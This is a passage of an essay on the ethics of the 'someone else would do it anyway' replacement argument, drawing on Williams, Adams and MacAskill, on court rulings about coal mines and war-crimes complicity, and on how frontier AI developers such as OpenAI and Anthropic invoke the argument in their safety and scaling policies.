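Glover accepted that a scientist with a large family and almost no other prospects may take a job developing weapons. Two years earlier, Bernard Williams described a very similar man and reached the opposite verdict. Williams's half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) attacks utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that judges outcomes by how much happiness they contain. One of his examples is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons.

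The older man isn't keen on them either. But he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man wants George to have the post partly because the other chemist's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

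George faces two versions of the replacement argument. The lesser-harm version applies because he would slow the research down, and the added-benefit version applies because his family needs the money. Williams makes the factual premises part of the story, so George can't reject the argument by disputing them.

### What the utilitarian answer leaves out

According to Williams, a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job and regard the answer as obvious. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. If George refuses and his rival speeds up the research, the extra progress counts against George as if he had made it himself.

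Williams thinks a utilitarian cannot reach a more comfortable answer by counting George's distress at doing the work. George is distressed because he believes the job is wrong, and by utilitarian standards that belief is mistaken. A utilitarian who counts such feelings might also have to favour removing a small, harmless minority whose mere presence upsets a large, prejudiced majority. He can avoid this by ignoring any distress that rests on views a utilitarian would reject, but then he has to ignore George's as well.

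Williams thinks the calculation misses George's relation to his own actions. Some of a person's projects are commitments on which he has built his life. A utilitarian must treat George's opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, which he should give up if doing so would increase the total. Here it would, because another man is enthusiastic about weapons, so George's decision depends on the projects of someone whose aims he detests. Thomas Hill makes a related point in *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil*: in a morally perfect world, nobody would have to consider doing a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one.

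Williams uses "integrity" to mean acting from the motives and attitudes that are most deeply one's own. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, though he thinks Jim, in his other example, should probably shoot. He gives no rule for telling such cases apart, but he asks how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present. This may explain part of the difference, since Jim can see the twenty captives, but nobody can say who, if anyone, will die because George's rival works faster.

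### The charge of self-indulgence

Suppose the rival finishes a nerve agent a year before George would have, and an army uses it during that year. The people it kills had no interest in George's integrity, and would have begged him to take the job if they had known about it. His refusal has kept his conscience clear, but it has harmed them and his own wife and children. He can't plead ignorance, because the older chemist told him what would happen. Glover called this fault "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue", a phrase that *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, a later essay by Williams, takes up.

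This accusation is serious only if refusing leaves the victims worse off. On the no-difference version of the replacement argument, it doesn't, so a seller who relies on that version can call refusers foolish for giving up the profit but can't accuse them of sacrificing anyone to their own purity. A seller who relies on the lesser-harm version can make that accusation, if the version's factual claims are true.

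Williams grants that refusing sometimes leads to a worse outcome. He is impatient with people who escape hard cases by supposing that some side effect will make refusing the better choice, and he thinks utilitarians and their opponents both do this. So he considers someone who refuses knowing that the outcome will be worse, and asks what calling that person self-indulgent adds. If it means only that the refuser isn't acting as a utilitarian, it is no argument for utilitarianism, so it must be a criticism of their motive.

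Williams has in mind a concern for one's own image. A self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity and enjoys expressing it, rather than thinking about what somebody needs, as a generous person would. Williams compares him to a man who acts out of a picture of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. Utilitarians can have this fault too. A utilitarian who abandons someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare may care more about being the sort of man who helps than about the people he is helping.

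Refusing therefore does not by itself make George self-indulgent. He is self-indulgent if he is thinking mainly about how refusing suits his picture of himself, but not if he is thinking about people choking on gas. He should be able to explain his decision without mentioning his integrity, since Williams thinks that integrity is not a motive and that people who have it are moved by the other things they care about.

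Williams says much the same about "not through me", the rule that Glover took from Solzhenitsyn. We can't tell from the words alone why the speaker refuses. He may fear contamination, which can be cowardly, or he may have ordinary reasons against the act and be unwilling to let other people's threats or example override them.

Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a refuser has, and Williams admits that refusers can't easily tell either. He treats how much a refuser gives up as some evidence of sincerity, and George would give up a lot. What the refuser does next is also evidence, since a chemist who cares about the victims will probably keep looking for ways to protect them, such as campaigning for a ban.

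But good motives don't make the victims any safer, and a man who isn't vain can still choose wrongly. Williams answers that people can't have deep commitments and also drop them whenever doing so would have better consequences. Glover suspected that those who defend refusers confuse judging a person's character with judging what he ought to do. Williams doubts that the distinction helps much here. If it is good that George is a man who can't do this work, and such a man would refuse even after thinking as carefully as he could, Williams sees little point in adding that he made a mistake. But a generally good disposition can still lead to disaster on one occasion, and the people who suffer could reasonably call the refusal a mistake.

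### Reasons to refuse that don't depend on purity

The philosopher Robert Adams defends some refusals that achieve nothing. *Symbolic Value* (Adams 1997) discusses an incident from June 1940, when the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who had publicly opposed the Nazis, was in a German café with a friend. A loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered, and the other customers sang and gave the Hitler salute. Bonhoeffer saluted too and told his astonished friend to raise his arm, because they would have to run risks for other things now, "but not for that salute". He later conspired against Hitler while working for German military intelligence, and the Nazis executed him for the conspiracy.

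Adams thinks it would have been admirable for Bonhoeffer to refuse the Nazi salute, even if it had changed nothing, though he doesn't claim that Bonhoeffer should have refused. Part of living well, in his view, is being for what is good and against what is evil, and people who can't affect an outcome can still take a side. Taking a side also matters to others, who care about who their allies are. Adams agrees that always putting such gestures before consequences would be selfish. If Bonhoeffer had had a unique chance to bring down the regime by pretending to be a Nazi, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible.

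Premise 1 of the replacement argument counts against the seller who uses it. The more certain it is that others would fully replace him, the less his refusal can help or harm the victims. That leaves his own profit as his only reason not to take a symbolic stand.

*Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes a similar case for the Jews who fought back in the ghettos with no hope of success. It argues that the threat of extermination required a response, even if nobody could avert it. But those fighters were responding to a wrong done to themselves, whereas George would be taking a stand on behalf of people who might prefer him to slow the research.

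Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, asks whether protest makes sense when it is risky and unlikely to help, and takes seriously the suspicion that protesters only want to look pure. One purpose of such protest can be to dissociate a person from wrongdoing by a group he belongs to. Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, explains that Hill requires the person both to condemn the wrong and to show this openly, so an employee who disapproves in silence or makes an empty gesture doesn't qualify. Purely symbolic protest is enough only when there is no opportunity for real opposition.

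Other philosophers Zheng discusses are stricter. Tracy Isaacs thinks that employees who want to escape blame for their employer's injustice must do something that puts their jobs at risk. Räikkä denies that purely symbolic protest removes any blame.

These conditions suit someone who already works for an arms company better than they suit George, who hasn't joined the laboratory and has little to dissociate himself from. Zheng also doubts that dissociation matters much for changing an unjust practice, because it draws attention away from the practice and towards which individuals are good. Her examples are political hashtags, but the worry applies to resignations too. An engineer who quietly leaves a weapons project may no longer deserve blame for it, but the project may continue unchanged.

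Refusing can also have practical benefits, such as protecting the worker's character. MacAskill acknowledges that altruists in jobs they hate may burn out, or absorb their colleagues' values and stop giving. He suggests that they promise their donations publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a binding legal deed. A deed can secure George's donations, but it can't preserve his dislike of chemical weapons, which the lesser-harm argument depends on. If he becomes as zealous as his rival after five years among weapons researchers, he will have achieved at most five years of slower work.

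A refusal may also influence other people. Williams thinks this effect is negligible for George, who isn't a public figure and whose colleagues have probably made up their minds. He allows that a prominent person, such as Sir Thomas More, can set a precedent that matters. He also observes that precedents can do harm because people misread them. A student who hears that George, a known opponent of chemical weapons, has joined the laboratory may conclude that the work is acceptable, without realising that he went there to slow it down. George can hardly correct the impression while he works there. A refusal is easier to understand, but it influences only those who hear about it, so George would have to tell people what he had turned down and might look self-righteous.

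### Engels and Schindler

MacAskill is willing to grant that George should refuse, but thinks few people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and some are still deciding what to care about. Others misunderstand the commitments they have. A climate campaigner, for example, might feel hostile to petrochemical companies because they damage the environment. If she could do more for the climate by working for one and giving away her salary, MacAskill argues, integrity requires her to revise her hostility.

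MacAskill gives the example of Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing the job on principle.

The example is convincing because Engels wanted to end capitalism, and staying out of business would not have brought that any closer. Other commitments are about what a person does himself. A pacifist who won't carry a rifle hasn't misunderstood his pacifism if a more violent man would carry it instead. MacAskill's argument applies to George if his aim is that the world should have fewer chemical weapons, since he can pursue that inside the laboratory. But if he is committed to never making them, the rival's zeal doesn't show that he is wrong to refuse.

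MacAskill uses the case of Oskar Schindler to answer objections about harm, but it also bears on integrity. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits, and later ammunition, for the German army. He used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks Schindler was right to do this even if he could have escaped instead, saving far fewer people. Anyone who thinks working for an immoral organisation is always wrong has to explain why almost everyone admires him.

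Schindler does refute that simple rule, but most people who use the replacement argument have little in common with him. They generally try to produce as much as they can sell. A tear-gas firm that secretly filled a third of its canisters with water would lose the contract as soon as the police noticed. Schindler's position also let him rescue victims of the regime he was supplying, and he spent his profits on them. An arms exporter normally pays its profits to its owners and gives nothing to the people its customers bomb.

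One way to test the comparison is to ask what the employer would do if it found out what the employee was doing. The Nazis would have stopped Schindler, and they executed Bonhoeffer. A petrochemical company would have no reason to mind if Sophie, MacAskill's engineer, gave her salary to charity, since she would still be doing her job. She is more like Engels than Schindler. George would be a little like Schindler, since he would hold the research back, but he would still be helping to develop the weapons and would have nobody to rescue.

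Both men are also famous because their plans worked. A factory owner who supplied the Nazis with the same intentions and failed to save anyone would probably look to historians like any other war profiteer. Someone who takes a harmful job with similar intentions can't know beforehand whether his plan will work.

### How far the reason extends

George's reason to refuse depends on what he cares about. The older chemist dislikes the weapons but has no deep commitment against them, so integrity gives him less reason to turn down the same post. Similarly, a tear-gas seller who has never cared about demonstrators can sell to the police without betraying anything he believes in. Integrity can justify a scrupulous person's refusal, but an argument that this seller should refuse needs another basis, such as his complicity or the insult to the victims.

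Other considerations can outweigh even a strong reason of this kind, as Williams thinks they probably do in Jim's case. The reason is also weaker when someone acts on behalf of others. Garcia Gibson's *Two views on political lesser evil* argues that doing the lesser evil in politics is always permitted and even required. Williams treats politics as a separate problem, partly because citizens expect politicians to achieve things that may involve distasteful acts. If Boris Johnson had been right that other arms suppliers would do more harm in Yemen, personal distaste for the trade would have been a poor reason for him to refuse a licence.

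Most companies probably lack integrity in this sense. Zheng notes that corporations can resemble moral agents because they have procedures for making decisions in response to reasons. A company can also adopt a principle and keep to it at some cost. But Williams's argument is about a person who would be estranged from himself if he gave up what his life is about. A board can abandon a policy quickly, and the only people estranged may be employees who joined because of it.

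A firm whose owner founded it on strong convictions may come close to George's case. In a large company whose shareholders come and go, "integrity" usually means keeping promises to customers, staff and investors. Such promises can still be a good reason to refuse. A drug maker that has promised never to supply drugs for executions should turn down a prison's order for them even if none of its directors objects to the death penalty.

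## Have courts accepted the argument?

Companies and governments have used the replacement argument in court to defend mines and oil wells, saying that other producers would supply the same fuel. Criminal defendants have argued that somebody else would have done what they did. Judges in fuel cases treat the argument as a claim about markets that needs evidence, and a few have accepted it. Criminal courts have almost always rejected it, even when it was probably true.

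### Coal leases in Wyoming

The US Bureau of Land Management approved four leases that would extend the life of one Wyoming coal mine by about four years and another by about nine. The mines produced almost a fifth of America's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6 percent of national emissions. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

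A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*. Judge Briscoe (2017) found that the bureau had no evidence that other mines could replace the coal, or at what price. The bureau had relied on a government energy forecast, but that forecast included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 and Americans used 16 percent less of it. That is about 0.3 percent less coal for each 1 percent increase in price, so other mines could replace all of the coal only if they could expand at no extra cost.

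The bureau had said the opposite about costs, warning that replacement coal would be more expensive and do more lasting environmental damage. This warning supports the lesser-harm version of the argument but undermines the no-difference version, since buyers will use less coal if it costs more.

The legal test was lenient toward the bureau, because American judges presume that an agency's decision is valid unless challengers show that it was "arbitrary and capricious". The environmental groups had given the bureau no data of their own, yet they won because the court found the assumption of perfect replacement unsupported and contrary to basic economics. The court did not require the bureau to use a particular economic model, and a reasoned estimate of 90 percent replacement might well have survived.

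The challengers won, but the ruling did not stop the mining. The court ordered the bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in force, including three that companies were already mining. The law allows an agency to choose the more harmful option as long as it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons.

The US Supreme Court has since made such challenges harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. It also ruled that the agency that approved an oil railway in Utah could leave emissions from the wells and refineries at either end out of its review. When an agency can leave out such emissions, it doesn't need to argue that they would have happened anyway.

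### A coal mine in New South Wales

In February 2019 the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for Rocky Hill, a proposed mine for coking coal, which is used to make steel. As the barrister Walker (2019) explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, the court decided the application on its merits rather than reviewing the legality of someone else's decision, so Chief Judge Brian Preston could weigh the evidence himself.

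The company, Gloucester Resources, called the economist Brian Fisher, who testified that steelmakers had few substitutes for coking coal. An analyst from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted that demand for seaborne coking coal would rise from 300 to 370 million tonnes a year by 2035. If steelmakers will pay almost any price for the coal, other mines will replace nearly all the coal that one mine doesn't produce.

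Tim Buckley, an analyst called as a witness by local opponents, answered that this forecast ignored the policies needed to meet the Paris climate targets. He cited an International Energy Agency scenario with an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C, in which demand for coking coal falls 39 percent between 2016 and 2040. In that scenario, mines that already have approval can meet the demand, so nobody needs to open a replacement for Rocky Hill.

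According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), this expert evidence allowed Preston to dismiss the "market substitution" defence. He found it was not certain that another mine would replace Rocky Hill. He added that a definite project with unacceptable effects does not become acceptable because a hypothetical one might have the same effects. This comes close to rejecting the argument's moral premise, though Preston was discussing an uncertain replacement, not a proven one. The mine's effects on the valley's landscape and community also counted against it.

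### How close to perfect?

The English case *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) shows how much proof the argument can require. The UK Supreme Court held that the council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil produced by a project in Surrey, because everyone agreed that someone would inevitably burn it.

Three months later, Mr Justice Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, applied that ruling to a planned coking-coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. The mine was to produce about 60 million tonnes of coal by 2049. An expert for the objectors estimated that burning it would release 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The developer, West Cumbria Mining, replied that its coal would cost about $70 a tonne to produce, compared with $75 to $165 for American coal. It argued that British and European steelmakers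 would therefore switch to its coal, and a similar amount of American coal would stay in the ground.

Holgate held that the company had to show both that its coal would displace American coal almost one for one and that nobody else would buy the displaced American coal. It had shown neither. About 30 percent of American coking-coal exports had gone to Asia in 2019 and 2020, and the company's own consultants expected more opportunities there.

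On the objectors' figures, the mine would raise global emissions unless it displaced other coal equal to at least 99 percent of its own output. On the company's later figures, the threshold was 91.5 percent, which implies that American coal causes about 9 percent more emissions per tonne than the mine's coal. If the mine displaced only 50 percent, it would add about 100 million tonnes of emissions.

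The minister who approved the mine had agreed that there could be "a significant degree of substitution", but concluded that total emissions would hardly change whether or not substitution was perfect. Holgate could not reconcile these findings and quashed the permission. He stressed that he was judging the minister's reasoning, not whether Britain should have the mine.

He also separated two effects that the company had treated as one. Mining the coal would cause someone to burn it, whatever happened in America. Any American coal left in the ground was a separate effect, which the company could try to prove and set against the first.

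### Decisions that let the argument stand

Queensland's courts have accepted the argument. In 2014 the state's Land Court found that if the proposed Alpha mine did not go ahead, power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere, so the mine would not raise global emissions. The Court of Appeal upheld this approach in *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016). But such findings depend on the evidence in each case. In 2022 the Land Court was not persuaded by a similar claim about Waratah Coal's proposed mine, and recommended that the government refuse the project.

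Ireland's Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2022, in a case Holgate discusses. A planned cheese factory in Kilkenny needed 450 million litres of milk a year, and opponents wanted the planners to count emissions from the cows. The planners had found that farmers would produce that milk with or without the factory, and the court let the approval stand. The evidence concerned existing milk supplies, so nobody had to predict how a world market would respond.

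The most important recent Australian case concerned extensions to two coal mines, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. Environmentalists asked the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, to consider what burning the coal would do to places such as the Great Barrier Reef. She accepted the climate science but declined to treat the mines as a "substantial cause" of the damage. She reasoned that the evidence did not show that Mount Pleasant would increase net global emissions, and that any increase would be very small, since the extension's 535 million tonnes would warm the world by about 0.00024°C. Environmental Justice Australia (2024), which represented the challengers, called the first reason the "drug-dealers defence".

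The challengers lost their appeal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2024), where three judges held that Plibersek's reasoning was legally open to her. The judges denied that it rested on replacement in the way the challengers claimed. They acknowledged that she had at some points assumed buyers would turn to other suppliers, but thought she had ample material to support that assumption. They therefore tolerated the argument but did not endorse it. The High Court of Australia refused a further appeal in *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc. v Minister for the Environment* (2024), noting that the lower court had not decided what "substantial cause" means.

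Holgate and the Australian judges applied different laws, but the burden of proof also mattered. West Cumbria Mining had to show that its mine would not increase emissions, whereas Plibersek asked whether the challengers' information showed that the Australian mines would. Nobody can measure precisely how much of a blocked mine's coal other producers would replace, so whichever side has to prove its case is likely to lose.

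Mount Pleasant's extension later failed on other grounds. Argus Media's *Australian court blocks Mt Pleasant coal mine extension* (2025) reports that a New South Wales appeal court blocked it in July 2025 because the state's planning commission had made an error in assessing it. The dispute was about whether the commission had to consider the effects of climate change in the mine's own locality. The company filed its appeal to the High Court of Australia that December, in *MACH Energy Australia Pty Ltd v. Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone*.

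### Defendants at Nuremberg and Hamburg

Franz Schlegelberger, Nazi Germany's acting justice minister in 1941 and 1942, said at his trial in Nuremberg that he had stayed in office because he feared a worse man would replace him. The American judges in the *Justice Case* (1947) agreed that there was much truth in this. Under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police took over much of the courts' work and murdered untold thousands of people.

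The judges convicted Schlegelberger even though the lesser-harm version of the argument has rarely had better evidence behind it. He had kept his ministry in Hitler's favour by using the courts to persecute Jews and Poles, and the judges thought it "cold comfort" to the survivors that the police had killed more people than the courts. He received a life sentence, the heaviest in that trial.

The diplomat Ernst von Weizsäcker made an argument closer to the added-benefit version, saying he had stayed at the Foreign Office to work for peace and against Hitler. The judges in the *Ministries Case* (1949) replied that hoping to get rid of the chief murderer later does not justify helping with murder now. They convicted him over the deportation of Jews from France.

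In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The court's legal adviser told its members to decide whether the SS had used the gas to kill Allied nationals, whether Tesch's firm had supplied it, and whether the accused knew its purpose. He did not ask them whether the SS could have bought it elsewhere. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, after being told there was no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. This concerned his power within the firm, not whether the SS could have found another supplier.

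### Erdemović and the men on the buses

On 16 July 1995, buses began bringing Muslim men from Srebrenica to a farm near Pilica, where Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, and his unit had orders to shoot them. Erdemović said that when he objected, he was told he could line up with the victims. He joined the firing squad and later estimated that he had killed about 70 of the roughly 1,200 people who died at the farm.

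After Dražen Erdemović confessed to the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the appeal judges had to decide whether duress, a threat that leaves someone no reasonable choice, could clear a soldier of killing innocent people. In October 1997 they ruled by three votes to two that duress could only reduce the sentence. Judges Gabrielle McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, in the majority, explained that their rule did not depend on weighing the harm of killing against the harm of refusing.

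Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, thought it could matter that others would have done the killing. Normally a man may not save his own life by taking someone else's. But if the other soldiers would have shot the same victims anyway, a soldier who refused would have saved nobody and been killed too. Cassese would have sent the case back for a trial on whether Erdemović had been in that position.

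Even Cassese did not accept that being replaceable was enough for a defence. Erdemović also had to have faced a grave threat to himself, just as Jim, in Bernard Williams's example, needs a reason as serious as saving nineteen lives. A volunteer in the same firing squad could also have said truthfully that the others would do the killing without him, but Cassese's reasoning would not have helped him because he faced no such threat.

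Later that day Erdemović refused to help kill about 500 more men in a public hall in Pilica, and other soldiers killed them. This shows that he was replaceable, and also that he could sometimes refuse without being killed. In 1998 the tribunal reduced his sentence from ten years to five, taking into account the duress, his age, his remorse and his help to investigators.

The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, adopted the same year, is closer to Cassese's view. It allows duress as a defence to any crime if the accused acted reasonably to avoid a threat of death or serious injury and did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he was avoiding. A soldier could argue that refusing would only have added his own death to the victims' deaths. He would first have to prove the threat, which the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen failed to do in 2021.

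### Why an accomplice can't point to a replacement

Erdemović fired the shots himself. Someone who only helps a criminal might seem to have a better excuse, but courts usually reject it too. In 1894 the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the case of a judge named Tally, who had stopped a telegram warning a man that killers were after him. The killers might have caught the man even if he had received the warning. The court held that Tally's help was enough if it "facilitated a result that would have transpired without it".

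English law takes a similar position. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court said that prosecutors who prove that someone intentionally assisted or encouraged a crime don't have to prove that this affected the outcome. The Yugoslav tribunal required prosecutors to show that help had a "substantial effect" on the crime, but not that the crime would have failed without it.

One reason courts reject the argument is that accepting it would often leave nobody to convict. If three friends each offer to drive a robber to the bank, whichever one drives could say that the other two were willing to do it. Accepting the argument would also reward criminals for recruiting more helpers than they need. It would be hard to prove, too, because a jury would have to decide what the robber would have done if his driver had refused, and the robber himself may not know.

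Courts also judge a crime as it actually happened, even when the accused was only a minor helper. In August 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld Irmgard Furchner's conviction as an accessory to more than 10,000 murders. She had been a teenage secretary at the Stutthof concentration camp, where the commandant could easily have found another typist. She received a suspended two-year sentence under juvenile law.

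Criminal courts ask what the accused did and knew because they are deciding whether to punish that person. A planning authority is deciding whether to allow the mine, so what other producers would do is relevant evidence of the difference the mine would make. Officials considering a tear-gas firm's application for an export licence could likewise reasonably ask how many canisters its rivals would supply. But if the firm's director sold gas to a police chief, knowing that the chief would use it to murder prisoners in their cells, the director could not use the availability of gas from rivals as a defence.

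## How have frontier AI developers used the argument?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of them. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who believe this and still build the models owe the public an explanation, and the replacement argument has been part of it since before OpenAI existed.

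### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI launched that December. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

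Altman was using the lesser-harm version. He assumed that somebody would build advanced AI, and hoped to change who built it first. He gave no reason in his email for thinking Google would do it worse.

In an email from September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) But they were writing mainly to object to Musk's demand for control of OpenAI, because they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Two of the people who had made the lesser-harm argument had begun to doubt that OpenAI would be any safer than Google if Musk controlled it.

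Altman's June 2015 plan for a public letter about regulation also contains a hint of the added-benefit version. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he wanted to release the letter only after the lab was under way, with a message about what constraints the world needs. Presumably he expected people to listen more closely to someone who was building the technology.

### Anthropic's calculated bet

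In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) says the company expected rapid AI progress to continue. Anthropic wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

Most of the document argues for the added-benefit version, with safety research as the benefit. Anthropic thought this research needed frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it. Renting access to a competitor's model would not be enough, since researchers have to develop models themselves to study their inner workings or retrain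 them.

Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described one way it had tried to limit this. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then other companies' models were close substitutes for Claude, so releasing it added less to what was already available.

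The document also considers a scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and to help the world's institutions prevent anyone from building it. The company committed to acting as if it might be in this scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, about how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic describes its own position there as "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is the lesser-harm version of the argument, with the factual premise stated only as a condition. Anthropic also concedes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under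 less commercial pressure.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument without the "if" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* the same month. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". "Nearly" implies some delay, and even a short one might matter a lot if safety researchers could use it.

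By November, Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously".

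Anthropic (2026) also claims to have influenced its rivals. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its own, and that some companies copied its filters against questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such policies. Anthropic says its policy helped inform these rules, but admits that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped and that the US federal government had made little progress on safety.

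Together, these statements make a better case than any arms exporter has offered. Suppose several companies can build equally powerful models, and if one left, the others would fill the gap within months. If the replacement rate is 0.95, a developer reduces harm by taking part as long as its rivals are at least about 5 percent more harmful. A developer can also publish a method for catching deceptive models that works on its competitors' models, whereas a careful exporter of tear gas does nothing to make its competitors' gas safer. A company that abstains can't run the experiments needed to develop such methods, and it probably has less say when governments write the rules. If the harm is a catastrophe that could kill everyone, even a slightly lower chance of it is worth a great deal to the people the company puts at risk.

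### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did, even though it may seem pointless for a careful company to stop if its rivals are careless.

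Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of the field, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This reasoning contains both the lesser-harm and the added-benefit versions of the argument. Anthropic adds that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

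The policy now has two lists. One contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains measures that the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix says when it will still delay. The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. They match the premises of the replacement argument closely:

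| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Premise that fails | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Others would do the same | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make strong safety arguments | Others would do at least as much harm | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it must |
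| Anything else, including too little information | Neither, as far as Anthropic can tell | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic promises to stop if its argument for continuing no longer holds. This makes its policy more consistent than most uses of the argument, since arms ministers rarely say what would change their minds. But under the appendix, either promise takes effect only with clear or strong evidence about rivals, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information. Christensen wanted arms sellers to presume that a sale makes a difference until evidence shows otherwise, whereas Anthropic is bound to delay only when evidence shows that its restraint would matter. Most uncertain cases are therefore left to Anthropic's judgment.

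In its February announcement, Anthropic gave other reasons for the revision besides its rivals. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The research institute RAND had judged in a report that the highest standard of protection against theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. An Anthropic executive gave TIME a shorter explanation, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

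### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

OpenAI had written a clause about rivals into its own policy in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then make the change only if:

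- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

If a competitor's chatbot already gives a novice all the help he needs to make a biological weapon, OpenAI's refusal to answer the same questions protects fewer people than before. The first condition lets OpenAI take this into account, which applies the no-difference version of the argument to one safeguard at a time. The third condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the worst company in the field, though it would allow OpenAI to drop to just above the worst.

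Even without this clause, the internal OpenAI group that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient has to consider the risk that other companies' models already create. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

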